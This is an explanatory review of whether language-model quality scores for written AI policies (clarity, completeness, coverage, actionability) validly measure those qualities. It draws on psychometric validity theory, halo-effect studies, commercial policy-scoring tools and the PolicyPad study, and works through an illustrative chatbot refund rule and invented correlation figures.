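# Construct validity of language-model quality scores for written AI policies

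## What is being scored, and what would make the score valid?

A written AI policy is a text that sets rules for an AI system or for the people who build or use it. Organisations now use large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to grade these policies. The model reads a policy and gives it a numerical score for a quality such as clarity, completeness, actionability (how easily a reader could act on it) or coverage of required topics. Construct validity, a term from psychology and educational testing, means how far evidence supports interpreting such a score as a measure of the intended quality for a given purpose.

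Construct validity is a concern here because a policy can get a high mark for clarity either by being clear or by being long, smoothly written and full of phrases that the grading model tends to reward. Readers can't tell which from the mark alone. Few researchers have studied this problem directly for AI policies. The theory comes from testing people, and much of the evidence comes from grading other kinds of documents.

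### The policies and their readers

Some policies are behaviour policies, which a model has to act on. A developer's model specification or constitution describes at length how its models should behave, and the developer may also train the models on it. A system prompt is a set of instructions that a company places before every conversation its chatbot has. An agent context file does a similar job for a software agent, which reads the file from a project folder before starting work.

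An organisation's AI-use policy tells employees which tools they may use and what data they may enter. *Policy Management Dashboard*, from the AI-governance vendor RecordPoint, describes software in which an organisation links its policy to an outside framework, names the people who must approve the text before publication, and tracks which employees have acknowledged it. Developers' safety frameworks set out which dangerous capabilities an AI company commits to test for, what results oblige it to add safeguards or stop, and who decides. Managers and safety staff carry out these commitments. Outsiders read them as promises, and some outside groups already publish ratings of the frameworks. Government documents bind or advise officials and regulated firms.

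What "clear" should mean for a policy depends on who reads it. An employee who cannot tell whether a rule covers a case can ask a colleague, but a model in the middle of a conversation will often choose an interpretation and continue.

Take a short behaviour policy that a company might give to its customer-service chatbot:

"The support assistant must get a supervisor's approval before any refund above $200, log each refund with its reason, and hand over to a person when a customer reports a safety problem."

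Parts of this rule leave little room for doubt. A refund of exactly $200 needs no approval, and a refund of $201 does. Small refunds must be logged too, because the word "each" includes them. Other parts are unclear. Two $150 refunds on one order are under the limit if the assistant counts them separately but over it if the assistant adds them together. A "safety problem" might be an overheating battery, a threatening message or a stolen password. The rule is also incomplete, because it doesn't cover what the assistant should do when no supervisor is on duty.

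### From the document to the number

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025), a position paper on language models as judges of text, describes a general scheme for such judging. The inputs are the text, the criteria, a decision whether to judge each text alone or against others, and sometimes a reference text for comparison. The outputs are a verdict (a number, a label or a rank), an explanation and suggestions for improvement.

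Usually, someone scores a policy by writing a rubric that defines a dimension such as clarity and describes each point on the scale, then using software to put the rubric and the policy into one prompt for a language model. The model generates a number, often with a paragraph of reasons, and the software stores the number or combines it with others. A more cautious approach breaks the dimension into items, which are narrow yes-or-no questions that a reader can answer with a quotation from the text, such as "Does the policy state the amount above which a refund needs approval?" The score is then a count of answers. The word "scorer" means the combination of the model and its version, the prompt, the rubric, the scale and the settings. Strictly speaking, changing any of these creates a different instrument.

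Two commercial products show what users see once a policy has been scored. Hyperproof's *Policy evaluation* describes an "AI assessment" of an organisation's policies in general, including any on AI. A user starts the assessment manually, and it produces an overall quality score from five equally weighted dimensions: Control Coverage, Operating Effectiveness, Framework Alignment, Governance & Lifecycle, and Clarity & Structure. Each dimension comes with an explanation of what it measures and, where applicable, the checks behind it.

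Three of the five dimensions, including Clarity & Structure, evaluate the policy's sections, and they score zero if the user has not yet divided the policy into sections in the software. With equal weights, such a policy can reach at most two fifths of the maximum overall score, however well it is written. Dividing the same text into sections removes this limit. Hyperproof tells its users about this, and the zeros may usefully prompt them to finish the set-up. But in the overall score, a zero for sections not yet assessed counts the same as a zero for very unclear writing.

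RecordPoint's *RexCommand Release Feb 2026* (2026) announced the *AI Policy Health Check*, a feature specifically for AI policies. A user can run it on a draft or published policy to check it against "industry best-practice standards". It returns a health score as a percentage, a breakdown of what the policy covers adequately, a summary of missing or partly covered areas, and a list of recommendations with suggested wording. The user can insert a recommended section into the policy with one click, edit it, save, and scan again to improve the score. RecordPoint's *Shadow AI is already inside your organization*, a promotional page, calls the check instant and automated. RecordPoint's description of the feature does not name the standards or state whether a language model does the scoring, so the check serves here only as an example of the kind of score that organisations now receive.

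*Tests as Measurements*, a National Academies chapter on high-stakes school tests, warns that pupils who practise on the actual test questions can raise their scores without improving the skill being tested. A similar problem arises when an author scans a policy, inserts the sections that the scorer recommends and scans it again. The percentage could rise whether the new text fills a real gap or is something nobody in the organisation intends to follow.

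### Construct, reliability, construct validity

Clarity cannot be measured directly. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) gave the classic account of how to study such qualities. They called the quality behind a score a construct, and said that construct validity needs investigation whenever no outside criterion or agreed body of content fully defines the quality.

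Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test, X, whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. Using X to predict sweating requires no interpretation of what X measures. Claiming that X measures proneness to anxiety does, because X might instead measure academic ambition, and ambitious students may also sweat at the news of failure. Cronbach and Meehl then add that X correlates at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale and at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, but hardly at all with vocational aims or social class. These results suggest that anxiety explains the scores better than ambition does. The same reasoning applies to a clarity score, where the rival explanation to rule out is "polish".

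Cronbach and Meehl defined a construct as an attribute of people, which would exclude attributes of a policy document. Forty years later, Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* extended "score" to ratings of objects and institutions, giving the quality of artistic products as an example. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, then applied these ideas to computer systems. They distinguish a construct from its operationalisation, the procedure that turns it into numbers, and argue that people who build such systems tend to confuse the two. "Clarity" on a dashboard names a construct, while the prompt, model and arithmetic that produce the figure are an operationalisation. Evidence is needed to establish whether that procedure measures clarity.

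Reliability, the simpler of the two properties, is how far a score stays the same when somebody measures the same document again. Jacobs and Wallach illustrate its absence with Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years of experience. A statistical model of teacher effectiveness gave him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though his teaching can hardly have changed that much. For texts that people grade by judgement, such as essays, the National Academies add a second form of reliability, agreement between two judges who apply the same criteria.

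A small equation helps to show why reliability does not suffice. Jacobs and Wallach write a measurement of a person's height as the true height plus an error. For a policy score it is useful to split the error in two:

score = quality + bias + noise

Averaging repeated runs reduces the noise, which varies around zero, but not the bias, which is the same in every run. If the scorer adds half a point to every policy with numbered headings, the average of ten runs will still include that half point, and more runs will only bring the average closer to the wrong value. Chehbouni and colleagues make the same distinction, treating random error as a matter of reliability and systematic error as a matter of validity. A scorer that measured only word count would be almost perfectly reliable, but it would not be a valid measure of policy quality.

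Messick describes two ways for a score to miss its construct. In construct underrepresentation, the assessment is too narrow. A clarity rubric that covers sentence length and headings but not undefined terms would miss the undefined "safety problem" in the refund rule. In construct-irrelevant variance, the assessment also measures something outside the construct, as when neat formatting raises a clarity score. Messick adds that the boundary is contentious because what counts as irrelevant depends on the construct. Skill in explaining mathematics is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs in a test of the broader ability that American mathematics teachers call mathematical power. Length presents the same difficulty for policies. It has no obvious place in a clarity score, but some link between length and completeness is expected because a policy that covers more will usually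 need more words.

### Four kinds of evidence

Validity theorists have drawn up longer lists, but four kinds of evidence do most of the work for scores of written policies.

Content validity starts with defining the quality to be scored. "Clear" may mean that an ordinary reader can follow the sentences without effort, or that two careful readers would apply each rule to the same cases. The refund rule does well in the first sense and less well in the second. When people understand a construct in several ways, Jacobs and Wallach ask whoever measures it to at least state which understanding they chose. Researchers often fail to do this. For example, Chehbouni and colleagues compared three papers that used language models to score the "fluency" of news summaries from the same well-known benchmark. One repeated the benchmark's definition and added a confusing explanation, one used its own definition,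 and one gave none. The scales also differed, with maximums of 3, 5, 10 and 100. Content validity also depends on how the parts of a score are weighted. In an overall score with five equal parts, a gain in one part offsets an equal loss in any other, and someone should be able to defend that trade-off.

A second kind of evidence is discriminant validity, which means that scores for two qualities correlate only as much as the qualities themselves do. If the company adds a sentence to the refund rule about what to do when no supervisor is on duty, the completeness score should rise, but the clarity score need not. If the two scores always rise and fall together across many policies, both probably reflect a single general impression.

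Researchers usually test convergent validity, or agreement with other measures, by comparing scores with expert reviewers' ratings. Agreement supports a score only to the extent that the other measure is trustworthy. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a psychiatrist who rates a patient as "rigid" partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter, and they see no reason to prefer such a rating to the test it is supposed to check. They also recall that people first accepted the thermometer because it agreed with their sense of warmth, and later it replaced that sense as the standard. Expert ratings of policies can likewise be a sensible starting point without being the final standard. Agreement between scorers that share a weakness is much weaker evidence. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. It would probably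 correlate with other scores that also treat arrests as a stand-in for crimes, and the agreement would hide their shared flaw. Two language models could similarly agree on a policy's score because both favor polished prose.

The fourth kind, predictive validity, is how well a score forecasts an outcome that someone measures separately. For the refund rule, one could give the assistant fifty refund requests and a few reports of smoking batteries, then count how often it seeks approval, logs the reason and hands over. Jacobs and Wallach insist that the outcome must not already be part of the score. This could matter for a dimension like Hyperproof's Operating Effectiveness if, as the name suggests, it draws on evidence of how controls work in practice. Forecasting that same evidence from the score would then not show predictive validity.

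A medical case that Jacobs and Wallach take from Obermeyer and colleagues shows how a failure of prediction can reveal a poor proxy. American health systems used software to select patients for extra care, with expected cost of care as a proxy for need. Black patients were less healthy than white patients with the same predicted cost, because they had had less access to care and so less had been spent on them at the same level of need. The cost figures seemed plausible, and comparing them with patients' health, which was not part of the model, showed that cost was a poor proxy for need.

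### What a 4 out of 5 would mean

Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, proposes that anyone who wants to rely on a score should first write out the argument from the raw result to the conclusion, including its assumptions, and then test whether the argument holds. If a scorer gives the refund rule 4 out of 5 for clarity, relying on that score means accepting several claims, each going further than the one before.

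1. The scorer would return a 4 again. If three runs give 3, 4 and 5, the 4 is merely the one that somebody happened to write down.
2. The 4 reflects how many ways a reader could take the rule. The rule is a single grammatical sentence of 34 words with three parallel parts, and a scorer that responded only to style might like it for that alone.
3. The missing point corresponds to a defect of the right size. If the rubric describes a 4 as "minor ambiguities that would not change how the rule is applied", then the scorer has in effect classed "safety problem" as a minor ambiguity. A customer with an overheating battery would have grounds to disagree.
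4. A 4 for this rule and a 4 for a forty-page AI-use policy stand for the same degree of clarity.
5. The assistant, on reading the rule, would apply it consistently.

Not everyone needs all five, so validity belongs to a use of the score. Kane says that people validate proposed interpretations and uses, never the test on its own, and that ambitious claims need more support than modest ones. The American testing profession's 2014 *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* take the same position. According to the National Institute of Statistical Sciences (NISS, 2015), they define validity by reference to the "proposed uses of tests" and require evidence for each use.

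The least demanding use is to prompt discussion. A drafting team runs the scorer, sees a 3 for clarity with a remark about the phrase "safety problem", and argues about what the phrase should cover. PolicyPad, a research tool in which experts draft behaviour policies together, is built for such conversations. The number hardly matters for this use, but the remarks need to point to real defects often enough to be worth reading. A false alarm wastes a few minutes. However, the team may take a high score to mean that it has nothing left to discuss.

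Ranking documents also depends on the fourth claim, whether a compliance office is deciding which of its thirty policies to rewrite first or an outside group is comparing developers' safety frameworks. The equation's bias term doesn't affect a ranking if it adds the same half point to every document, but it distorts the ranking if it differs between documents. A bias that grew with length, for example, would push the longest documents to the top. If repeated runs on one policy commonly differ by half a point, a gap of two tenths between two policies could easily be noise. The National Academies recommend reporting a margin of error with each score for this reason.

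Approval is the most demanding use of the scores. Suppose a company lets any behaviour policy that scores 4 or more for clarity go live without further review. The absolute score now matters, so even a constant bias does harm, because an extra half point on every document pushes some of them over the threshold. The company also assumes the fifth claim, that policies above the threshold lead to acceptable behaviour, and takes responsibility for what happens when that assumption fails. Kane holds that the consequences of a use are part of its evaluation, and bad enough consequences can rule the use out. Policy writers who know the threshold will write to meet it, and a scorer that performed well on policies written without that knowledge may perform worse on theirs.

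Kane adds that evidence supporting an interpretation of a score does not by itself justify a use based on that interpretation. A scorer might measure clarity extremely well and still be the wrong basis for approving a policy. For example, "The support assistant must grant every refund at once and must never hand a customer over to a person" is clearer than the original rule and could fairly earn a 5 for clarity, but it should not be approved.

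## What do the dimensions mean, and can a model tell them apart?

Published rubrics define terms such as "clarity" and "completeness" differently, and when a language model rates one document on several dimensions, the scores may all reflect a single overall judgment. Users who see separate scores for clarity and completeness on a dashboard may therefore be wrong to assume that each term has a definite meaning or that the two scores respond to different features of the text.

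### Clear to whom, complete against what?

Some of the most detailed definitions come from a framework for grading summaries of AI training content. The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to publish these summaries, following an official template. *Development of a Quality Assessment Framework for the AI Act's Article 53(1)(d)* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) presents 242 questions for grading them, each tied to one dimension of quality. The summaries report facts and set no rules, so they are not written AI policies, but anyone who grades them for clarity or completeness still has to define those terms.

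Under these definitions, a summary's transparency consists of clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness. Information is clear if it is unambiguous, easy to understand and hard to misinterpret, and complete if it answers what the template asks for and includes what is necessary. A summary's usefulness depends on accessibility, which is how easily people can find and navigate the information, and comprehension, which is whether the intended audience can understand it. Clarity and comprehension overlap, since a document that is easy to understand should score higher on both.

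To turn the definitions into items, they split each field of the template into separate pieces of information. For example, one field takes both the provider's name and its contact details. The completeness item for contact details is whether the summary gives any. The clarity item is whether they lead to a specific contact point instead of the company's general correspondence address. The comprehension item for the provider's name is whether a reader could trace it to an individual organisation. An assessor can answer items like these by pointing to a line in the document.

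It is less clear why some items count towards the dimension they do. The clarity items include whether the company published the summary in good time and whether it links to all earlier versions, while "Document must be readable" counts towards comprehension. A company could therefore raise its clarity score by publishing the same text sooner. Unless clarity means something much broader than its definition suggests, differences in punctuality add what Messick calls construct-irrelevant variance to the score.

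Completeness is easier to define for these summaries because the template lists what they should contain. A company that writes refund rules for its chatbot usually has no such template, so whoever scores the rules must choose a list. *Sci2Pol* (Wu, Furnas and colleagues, 2025) takes its list from a source text. It is a benchmark for how well language models turn a scientific paper into a policy brief, a short document that advises policymakers. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scores whether all the major policy implications appear, and the paper and an expert-written brief limit what could be missing. The refund rule has no comparable source. A scorer using a list of situations that support staff meet would find that it lacks an instruction for a shift with no supervisor, while a scorer using a list of data-protection duties would find almost everything missing.

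Comparing the wording with a reference text would not solve the problem. Wu and colleagues found that BERTScore, an automatic measure of text similarity, stayed high even when a brief lacked key sections, because the remaining words overlapped with the reference. They also use "completeness" for research findings and "coverage" for policy implications, apparently with similar meanings. Giving the two words distinct meanings helps with written AI policies, because a policy can mention a topic and still leave most cases under it undecided.

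Wu and colleagues define actionability as whether a brief's implications are concrete, tied to evidence and useful for policy. Their intended reader is a policymaker with a decision to make, for whom evidence matters. This definition would fit a behaviour policy badly, because a chatbot can follow the refund rule even though the rule gives no evidence for its $200 limit. An outsider reading a developer's safety framework might reasonably want both a concrete threshold and a reason for it.

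In *Granite. Trust Policy Tools*, Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues at IBM Research (2026) require a behaviour policy to be "human understandable", so that a lawyer can write one without learning a programming language, and "machine actionable", so that software can use it to generate training examples, test compliance and check replies while the application runs. They argue that free-form policies are not machine actionable because their ambiguities make them impossible to enforce or test reliably. They propose instead a structured file that lists, for each risk, what a reply must not contain, what it may contain, how the model should respond, and which error the software should raise when a reply breaks the rule.

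The rules within that structure are still ordinary sentences, so the structure makes them easier to find and compare but doesn't remove much of their ambiguity. For example, a sample policy on alcohol forbids "information that normalizes underage alcohol consumption". A lawyer may find the phrase clear enough, but a program still has to determine whether it covers a plot summary of a novel about teenage drinkers.

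IBM tried the format in two small exercises with its intended users. In one, five people with legal, cybersecurity or AI backgrounds revised ready-made policies for 102 risks, and a sixth, with real authority in the organisation, decided which to approve as if they were going into use. Through discussion, the participants reduced the 102 policies to 80, mainly by merging duplicates and regrouping risks. The approver also rejected some because the risks did not need mitigating in the scenario. A scorer that measured coverage against the original list would have counted those deliberate omissions as gaps.

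In the other exercise, three legal experts wrote a new policy from scratch. They understood the format easily but left the fields for version, error and reply type empty. Participants in the larger exercise had mostly ignored those fields too. Baracaldo and colleagues point out that developers can fill them in later. Until then, the policy lacks information the enforcement software needs, though it is complete for the lawyers' purposes. The exercises had nine participants and didn't test whether different readers applied a rule in the same way, so they are better evidence of how people use the format than of how clear it is.

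Definitions like these would suit written AI policies. Each includes a reader and a standard, and the last column applies the definition to the refund rule.

| Dimension | Reader | Standard | A shortfall in the refund rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity: careful readers apply each rule to the same cases | Whoever must follow the rule | Test cases on which readers can agree or differ | "Safety problem" has several plausible meanings |
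| Completeness: the policy settles the cases it is meant to settle | Whoever answers for the decisions | A list of situations the policy should resolve | No instruction for a shift without a supervisor |
| Coverage: the policy addresses every required topic | A compliance office, regulator or customer | A named list of topics | Nothing on customers' personal data |
| Actionability: the reader can carry out the rule as written | The person or software that must act | The tools and authority that reader has | No stated way to reach a supervisor |

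### PolicyPad and a disputed standard

Experts may not accept a written standard. Feng, Kuo and colleagues (2026) met this problem in their own evaluation for *PolicyPad*, a study of how experts draft behaviour policies. They first observed nine mental-health experts who drafted policies with OpenAI in 19 workshops over 15 weeks. The experts spent much of their time on wording and could not see how a model would act on their rules.

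PolicyPad, the tool that came out of those workshops, puts a shared text editor beside a chatbot that follows the current draft. The chatbot runs on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which receives the policy in its system prompt. Experts can open a sample conversation, change a rule and regenerate the reply to see the effect. They can also rewrite a reply by hand, and OpenAI's o4-mini then suggests a rule that would steer the chatbot towards the rewritten version. The experts in the study accepted every suggestion, though one admitted accepting them even when they weren't "dead on" because they prompted other ideas.

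The editor also holds a list of heuristics, which are short statements of what a good policy should be like. The study started with three:

- Policy statements should be clear and precise.
- A statement that applies only in some scenarios should make its scope clear.
- The policy should draw on real-world professional practice.

Each time a group saves its draft, o4-mini checks the text against the list and highlights any heuristic it rates as unmet. Feng and colleagues intended the result to draw attention to the heuristics and start a discussion, and the group can override it. They therefore rely on their automated rater much less than a company does when it approves policies by score.

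To evaluate PolicyPad, the researchers recruited 22 experts, ten in mental health and twelve in law, and divided them into eight groups. Each group spent 25 minutes drafting one section of a policy in PolicyPad and 25 minutes drafting another in a simpler baseline, which had the editor and the chatbot but no built-in scenarios or heuristics check. The researchers varied which system each group used first and which section it wrote in each system.

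The mental-health groups and the lawyers responded differently to the heuristic about professional practice. Three of the four mental-health groups used it to discuss motivational interviewing, a basic therapy technique, and wrote parts of the technique into their rules. Some of the lawyers objected to the heuristic. One suggested removing it because lawyers' rules of professional responsibility do not bind non-lawyers. Another observed that if those rules did apply, the model "cannot even begin to suggest answers". If o4-mini had marked a legal draft down for neglecting professional practice, it could have applied the heuristic correctly and still penalised the policy these lawyers thought better.

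Groups also added their own heuristics. One mental-health group's draft was presumably clear to the people who wrote it, but they noticed that they would have to explain some of its terms to the facilitator, who was not a clinician, so they added requirements for definitions and examples. A legal group whose policy was growing longer added that no two statements should conflict.

After the sessions, each group rated a policy that another group in its profession had written. The survey asked how far the policy addressed important considerations, how far the rater agreed with it, and how well it satisfied the three starter heuristics. Feng and colleagues did not analyse the answers to the heuristics question because not all the experts turned out to agree with the heuristics, so a high rating might not have been the good sign the researchers had assumed. This problem of content validity arose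 with human raters. A language model would have given more consistent ratings, but it would have applied the same disputed standard.

On the other two questions, the typical rating was 4 out of 5 for both systems, with no significant difference between them. But more of the policy statements drafted in PolicyPad were novel, at 51.9% (40 statements) compared with 18.2% (10 statements) in the baseline. A statement counted as novel if it added something to OpenAI's Model Spec, Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and an earlier set of principles from legal experts.

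GPT-4.1 screened the statements first, using three prompts with different definitions of novelty. Only statements it labelled novel under all three went to two members of the research team, who made the final decision. Their initial kappa was 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They disagreed mainly about what "novel" meant, and settled all but two cases by discussion. Those two statements were counted as not novel.

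The novelty result does not show that the PolicyPad drafts were better, because a new rule can be a bad one. The equal ratings are also hard to interpret. The drafts may have been equally good, or colleagues with similar training, asked broad questions, may have given a 4 to almost anything sensible. Feng and colleagues suspect a positive bias of this sort. This makes it harder to validate a scorer, because peer ratings and novelty counts are both reasonable to collect but would have given different impressions of the same policies.

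### One impression behind several marks

Even when each dimension has an agreed definition, a rater may fail to score the dimensions separately. The halo effect occurs when a rater's general impression influences the ratings of every dimension. For example, a compliance officer who likes the look of a policy may rate it higher for completeness without checking what it leaves out.

Psychologists have studied the effect in human raters for a century. Language models may also produce it when one prompt asks for five marks, because they write the marks in sequence and each mark becomes part of the input for the next. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares several kinds of automated judge, and in its main runs the language models judge one criterion at a time. The paper cites Thorndike's 1920 work on human raters and more recent findings of related effects in language models.

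A high correlation between two marks does not prove a halo effect. Careful organisations may well write policies that are both clearer and more complete, and an accurate scorer would then give them higher marks for both. To separate the explanations, an investigator needs to measure the same qualities in a second way. The results can be laid out in a multitrait-multimethod matrix, which the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed in 1959. It is a table of correlations among at least two qualities ("traits"), each measured by at least two methods.

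The methods should differ enough not to share the same errors, so a second language model would be a poor choice. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares how language models describe themselves with how they behave. It uses human ratings as its main criterion because language-model judges work in text, like the models they rate, and may have correlated biases.

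Suppose a language model and a panel of experts both rate 100 behaviour policies for clarity and completeness. The figures below are invented. Those in brackets are reliabilities, the correlation between each set of scores and a second set produced by repeating the ratings.

| | Model: clarity | Model: completeness | Experts: clarity | Experts: completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model: clarity | (0.93) | | | |
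| Model: completeness | 0.88 | (0.94) | | |
| Experts: clarity | 0.45 | 0.41 | (0.80) | |
| Experts: completeness | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.35 | (0.78) |

The model's clarity score correlates at 0.45 with the experts' clarity score, which alone would suggest modest convergent validity, and at 0.42 with their completeness score. It therefore carries hardly any information about clarity in particular. The model's clarity and completeness scores correlate with each other at 0.88, far more strongly than with their expert counterparts (0.45 and 0.50, respectively). Campbell and Fiske's reasoning requires the opposite pattern, in which two measures of one quality agree more closely than measures of two different qualities, even when a single method produced both of the latter.

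One possible defence of the model is that the experts are simply less consistent, which drags down every correlation with their ratings. A standard correction allows for this:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of one score × reliability of the other)

The correlation between the model's and the experts' clarity scores rises from 0.45 to 0.52. The correlation between the two dimensions rises from 0.88 to 0.94 for the model and from 0.35 to 0.44 for the experts. Inconsistent scoring by the experts therefore cannot explain the pattern. On these figures, the model barely distinguishes between the two dimensions.

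The experts may also be wrong about how separate the qualities are. Their ratings may show a halo effect too, in which case 0.35 overstates the true link between clarity and completeness. They may also have used "completeness" in different senses, which would lower the figure. Like any other test, the matrix depends on how the qualities are defined.

### What language models do with separate dimensions

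The closest large test used student essays. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve language models scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which awards separate marks for five competencies. Correlations between the models' marks for different competencies ranged from 0.48 to 0.79, but good writers tend to do well on several competencies at once, so these correlations are weak evidence for or against a halo effect.

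Sunkavalli therefore fitted a statistical model that predicts each mark from essay quality, rater severity and competency difficulty, then examined the residuals, which are the differences between the actual and predicted marks. If a rater who marks an essay higher than predicted on one competency also tends to mark it higher than predicted on the others, the residuals correlate, and this correlation is the measure of halo. It averaged 0.264 across the twelve language models, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49.

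Whether the models show more halo than human raters depends on the comparison. Sunkavalli's planned comparison was with trained humans who had rated English essays on different traits, and the models' halo exceeded the human average by slightly more than the margin set beforehand. In a later check, models and humans rated the same English essays on the same traits. The models' median halo was 0.19 on one set of essays, against 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters, and 0.37 on the other, against 0.53 and 0.59. On both sets, no model exceeded the human rater with more halo.

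Sunkavalli treats the question as unresolved, partly because the check came after the planned result was known. The measure is also unstable. The same human raters had values between 0.00 and 0.26 when analysed alone, and between 0.36 and 0.59 when analysed together with the models. These results therefore give reason to expect some halo from both language models and trained people, but they do not support the claim that the models are more prone to it.

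When Sunkavalli asked for each competency in a separate call, the median halo among six cheaper models fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six improved. This too was an exploratory test on essays. The same change is easy to try on policies, but it requires more calls and left about half the halo in place. One explanation may be that a model that gives polished prose higher scores can do so in every call.

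A different failure appears when a judge gives marks for each dimension and then an overall verdict of its own. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) describes a test called schematic adherence, which measures how far the verdict follows from the marks. The investigator fits a regression:

overall verdict = b₀ + b₁ × clarity + b₂ × completeness + … + error

A second version adds squares and products of the marks, in case the judge is, for example, especially harsh on documents that are weak in two respects. R² is the share of the variation in the verdicts that the marks account for, and the result is the higher R² of the two versions. In earlier work that the paper cites, R² ran from 0.10 for DeepSeek-R1-32B, whose marks left nine tenths of the variation in its verdicts unexplained, to 0.74 for GPT-4o-mini. Both are older models, and the figures don't come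 from written AI policies.

The paper attributes the unexplained part to implicit bias, meaning influences outside the rubric. Random variation in the verdicts would also lower R², so the unexplained part mixes bias with noise. A high R² would not rule out a halo effect, because one general impression could influence both the marks and the verdict.

Researchers sometimes check internal consistency, which is how strongly the answers meant to measure one quality rise and fall together. Feuer and colleagues (2025), cited in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* for halo-like effects, computed Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency, for each rubric factor and used it to compare four language-model judges. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) explains why these coefficients provide little information about a judge considered alone.

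In Zhu's experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against ten-point checklists. On the 180 answers with usable verdicts, it misjudged 4.72% of the checklist points. These errors left the version of alpha for yes-or-no items almost unchanged, at 0.522 for the model's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones. When Zhu scattered errors at random at the same rates, the average coefficient dropped to 0.470. The model's real errors clustered by question and within answers, which offset that drop.

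A halo effect could also raise the internal consistency of a policy score. If a scorer answers "yes" to every clarity item for the policies it favours, and answers "no" more readily for the others, its errors are correlated, which can make the items agree more closely. Close agreement among ten clarity items therefore doesn't show whether they measure clarity or polish.

### Adding the dimensions up

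Many scorers combine the dimensions into a composite, or weighted overall score. For the training-data summaries, Blankvoort and colleagues give each item a weight from 1 to 25, based on how important they thought the information was and how its absence would affect the summary's users. They convert the weighted total to a percentage of the maximum possible score, and then to a grade, from A+ (95% or more) down to F. They acknowledge that the weights are subjective. They also grade transparency and usefulness separately and report scores by section and dimension, so readers can see where a summary lost points.

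For example, four items cover the provider's identity, each with a weight of 5. A company that gives a traceable name but only its general postal address loses the clarity item and earns 15 points out of 20. A company that gives the name but no contact details earns 10, because it fails the completeness item and also the clarity item that depends on it, unless the assessor sets the clarity item aside as inapplicable. Because one omission can lower both dimensions, items built this way make clarity and completeness correlate whether a person or a model answers them.

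Under these weights, meeting twenty-five items with a weight of 1 fully makes up for missing one item with a weight of 25. If a policy must name the person who can shut a system down, a separate pass-or-fail requirement enforces this better than a large weight.

A halo effect means that the choice of weights has little effect on the overall ranking. In the invented matrix, the model's scores for clarity and completeness correlate at 0.88. Suppose the two dimensions have the same spread, and one company weights them equally while another gives clarity 80% and completeness 20%. The two companies' overall scores would correlate at 0.99. If they used the experts' ratings, which correlate at 0.35, their overall scores would correlate at 0.92.

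Averaging also strengthens whatever the dimensions share. If k equally spread dimensions all correlate with one another at r, and a single common influence explains those correlations, its share of the variation in their average is

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

When five dimensions correlate at 0.35, their common influence accounts for 73% of the variance in their average. At 0.88, it accounts for 97%. The average is then an excellent measure of that influence, whether it is quality or fluent writing. If it is fluent writing, a report that lists five dimensions under the total gives a misleading impression of breadth.

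Checking agreement with experts only on the total score may not reveal this. In the invented matrix, the average of the model's two scores correlates at 0.56 with the average of the experts' two scores, which is higher than the correlation for either dimension alone. A vendor could truthfully report that the overall score agrees with experts better than its parts do. That agreement might justify using the overall score to rank documents roughly, if nobody needs to know why one policy ranks above another.

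Drafting teams usually do need to tell the dimensions apart. A team that sees 3 for clarity and 4 for completeness will probably work on the wording first because of the gap between the two scores. If the scores are equally spread, the reliability of the gap is their average reliability minus their correlation, divided by one minus their correlation. For the model, this is (0.935 − 0.88) / (1 − 0.88), or 0.46, although each of its scores has a reliability above 0.9. For the experts, it is 0.68, although their individual scores are less reliable than the model's. The model's gaps correlate with the experts' gaps at only 0.21, so a team that used the model's gaps to choose between rewriting sentences and adding missing content would be relying on little more than noise.

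## How much does the score depend on which model scores, and how it is asked?

In the invented matrix of model and expert ratings, the model's clarity scores had a reliability of 0.93, because a second round of scoring gave almost the same numbers. Both rounds used the same model and prompt, so the 0.93 does not measure how much an unchanged policy's score might change if a company moves to a newer model, rewords its rubric or replaces a five-point scale with a ten-point one.

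Suppose the refund rule scores 4 for clarity in March and 3 in June, although nobody has edited it. Chance, a new model version or a reworded prompt could explain the drop. Researchers have measured how large these effects can be on essays, summaries, exam answers and chatbot replies, but not on written AI policies.

### The same scorer, run again

A language model generates text by choosing each word from a list of likely candidates, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most likely candidate, so the same prompt should always give the same score, but scores from hosted models may still vary. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) explains that runs can differ because providers process many users' requests together in batches and because some models route text through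 different parts of their network.

*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) ran seven models twice at temperature 0 on five sets of texts. The share of texts that got exactly the same score both times ranged from 64.3% to 97.7%. The lowest figure came from a ten-point scale, which leaves more room for small differences between runs.

A model's repeated scores for the same text vary more at higher temperatures. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a model scored 30 chatbot replies five times each. The standard deviation of the five scores averaged 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.0. Ranking the replies by average score worked about equally well at all three settings, but the replies came from three widely spaced levels, which made them easy to rank. For a policy near an approval threshold, the same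 variation could change whether it passes.

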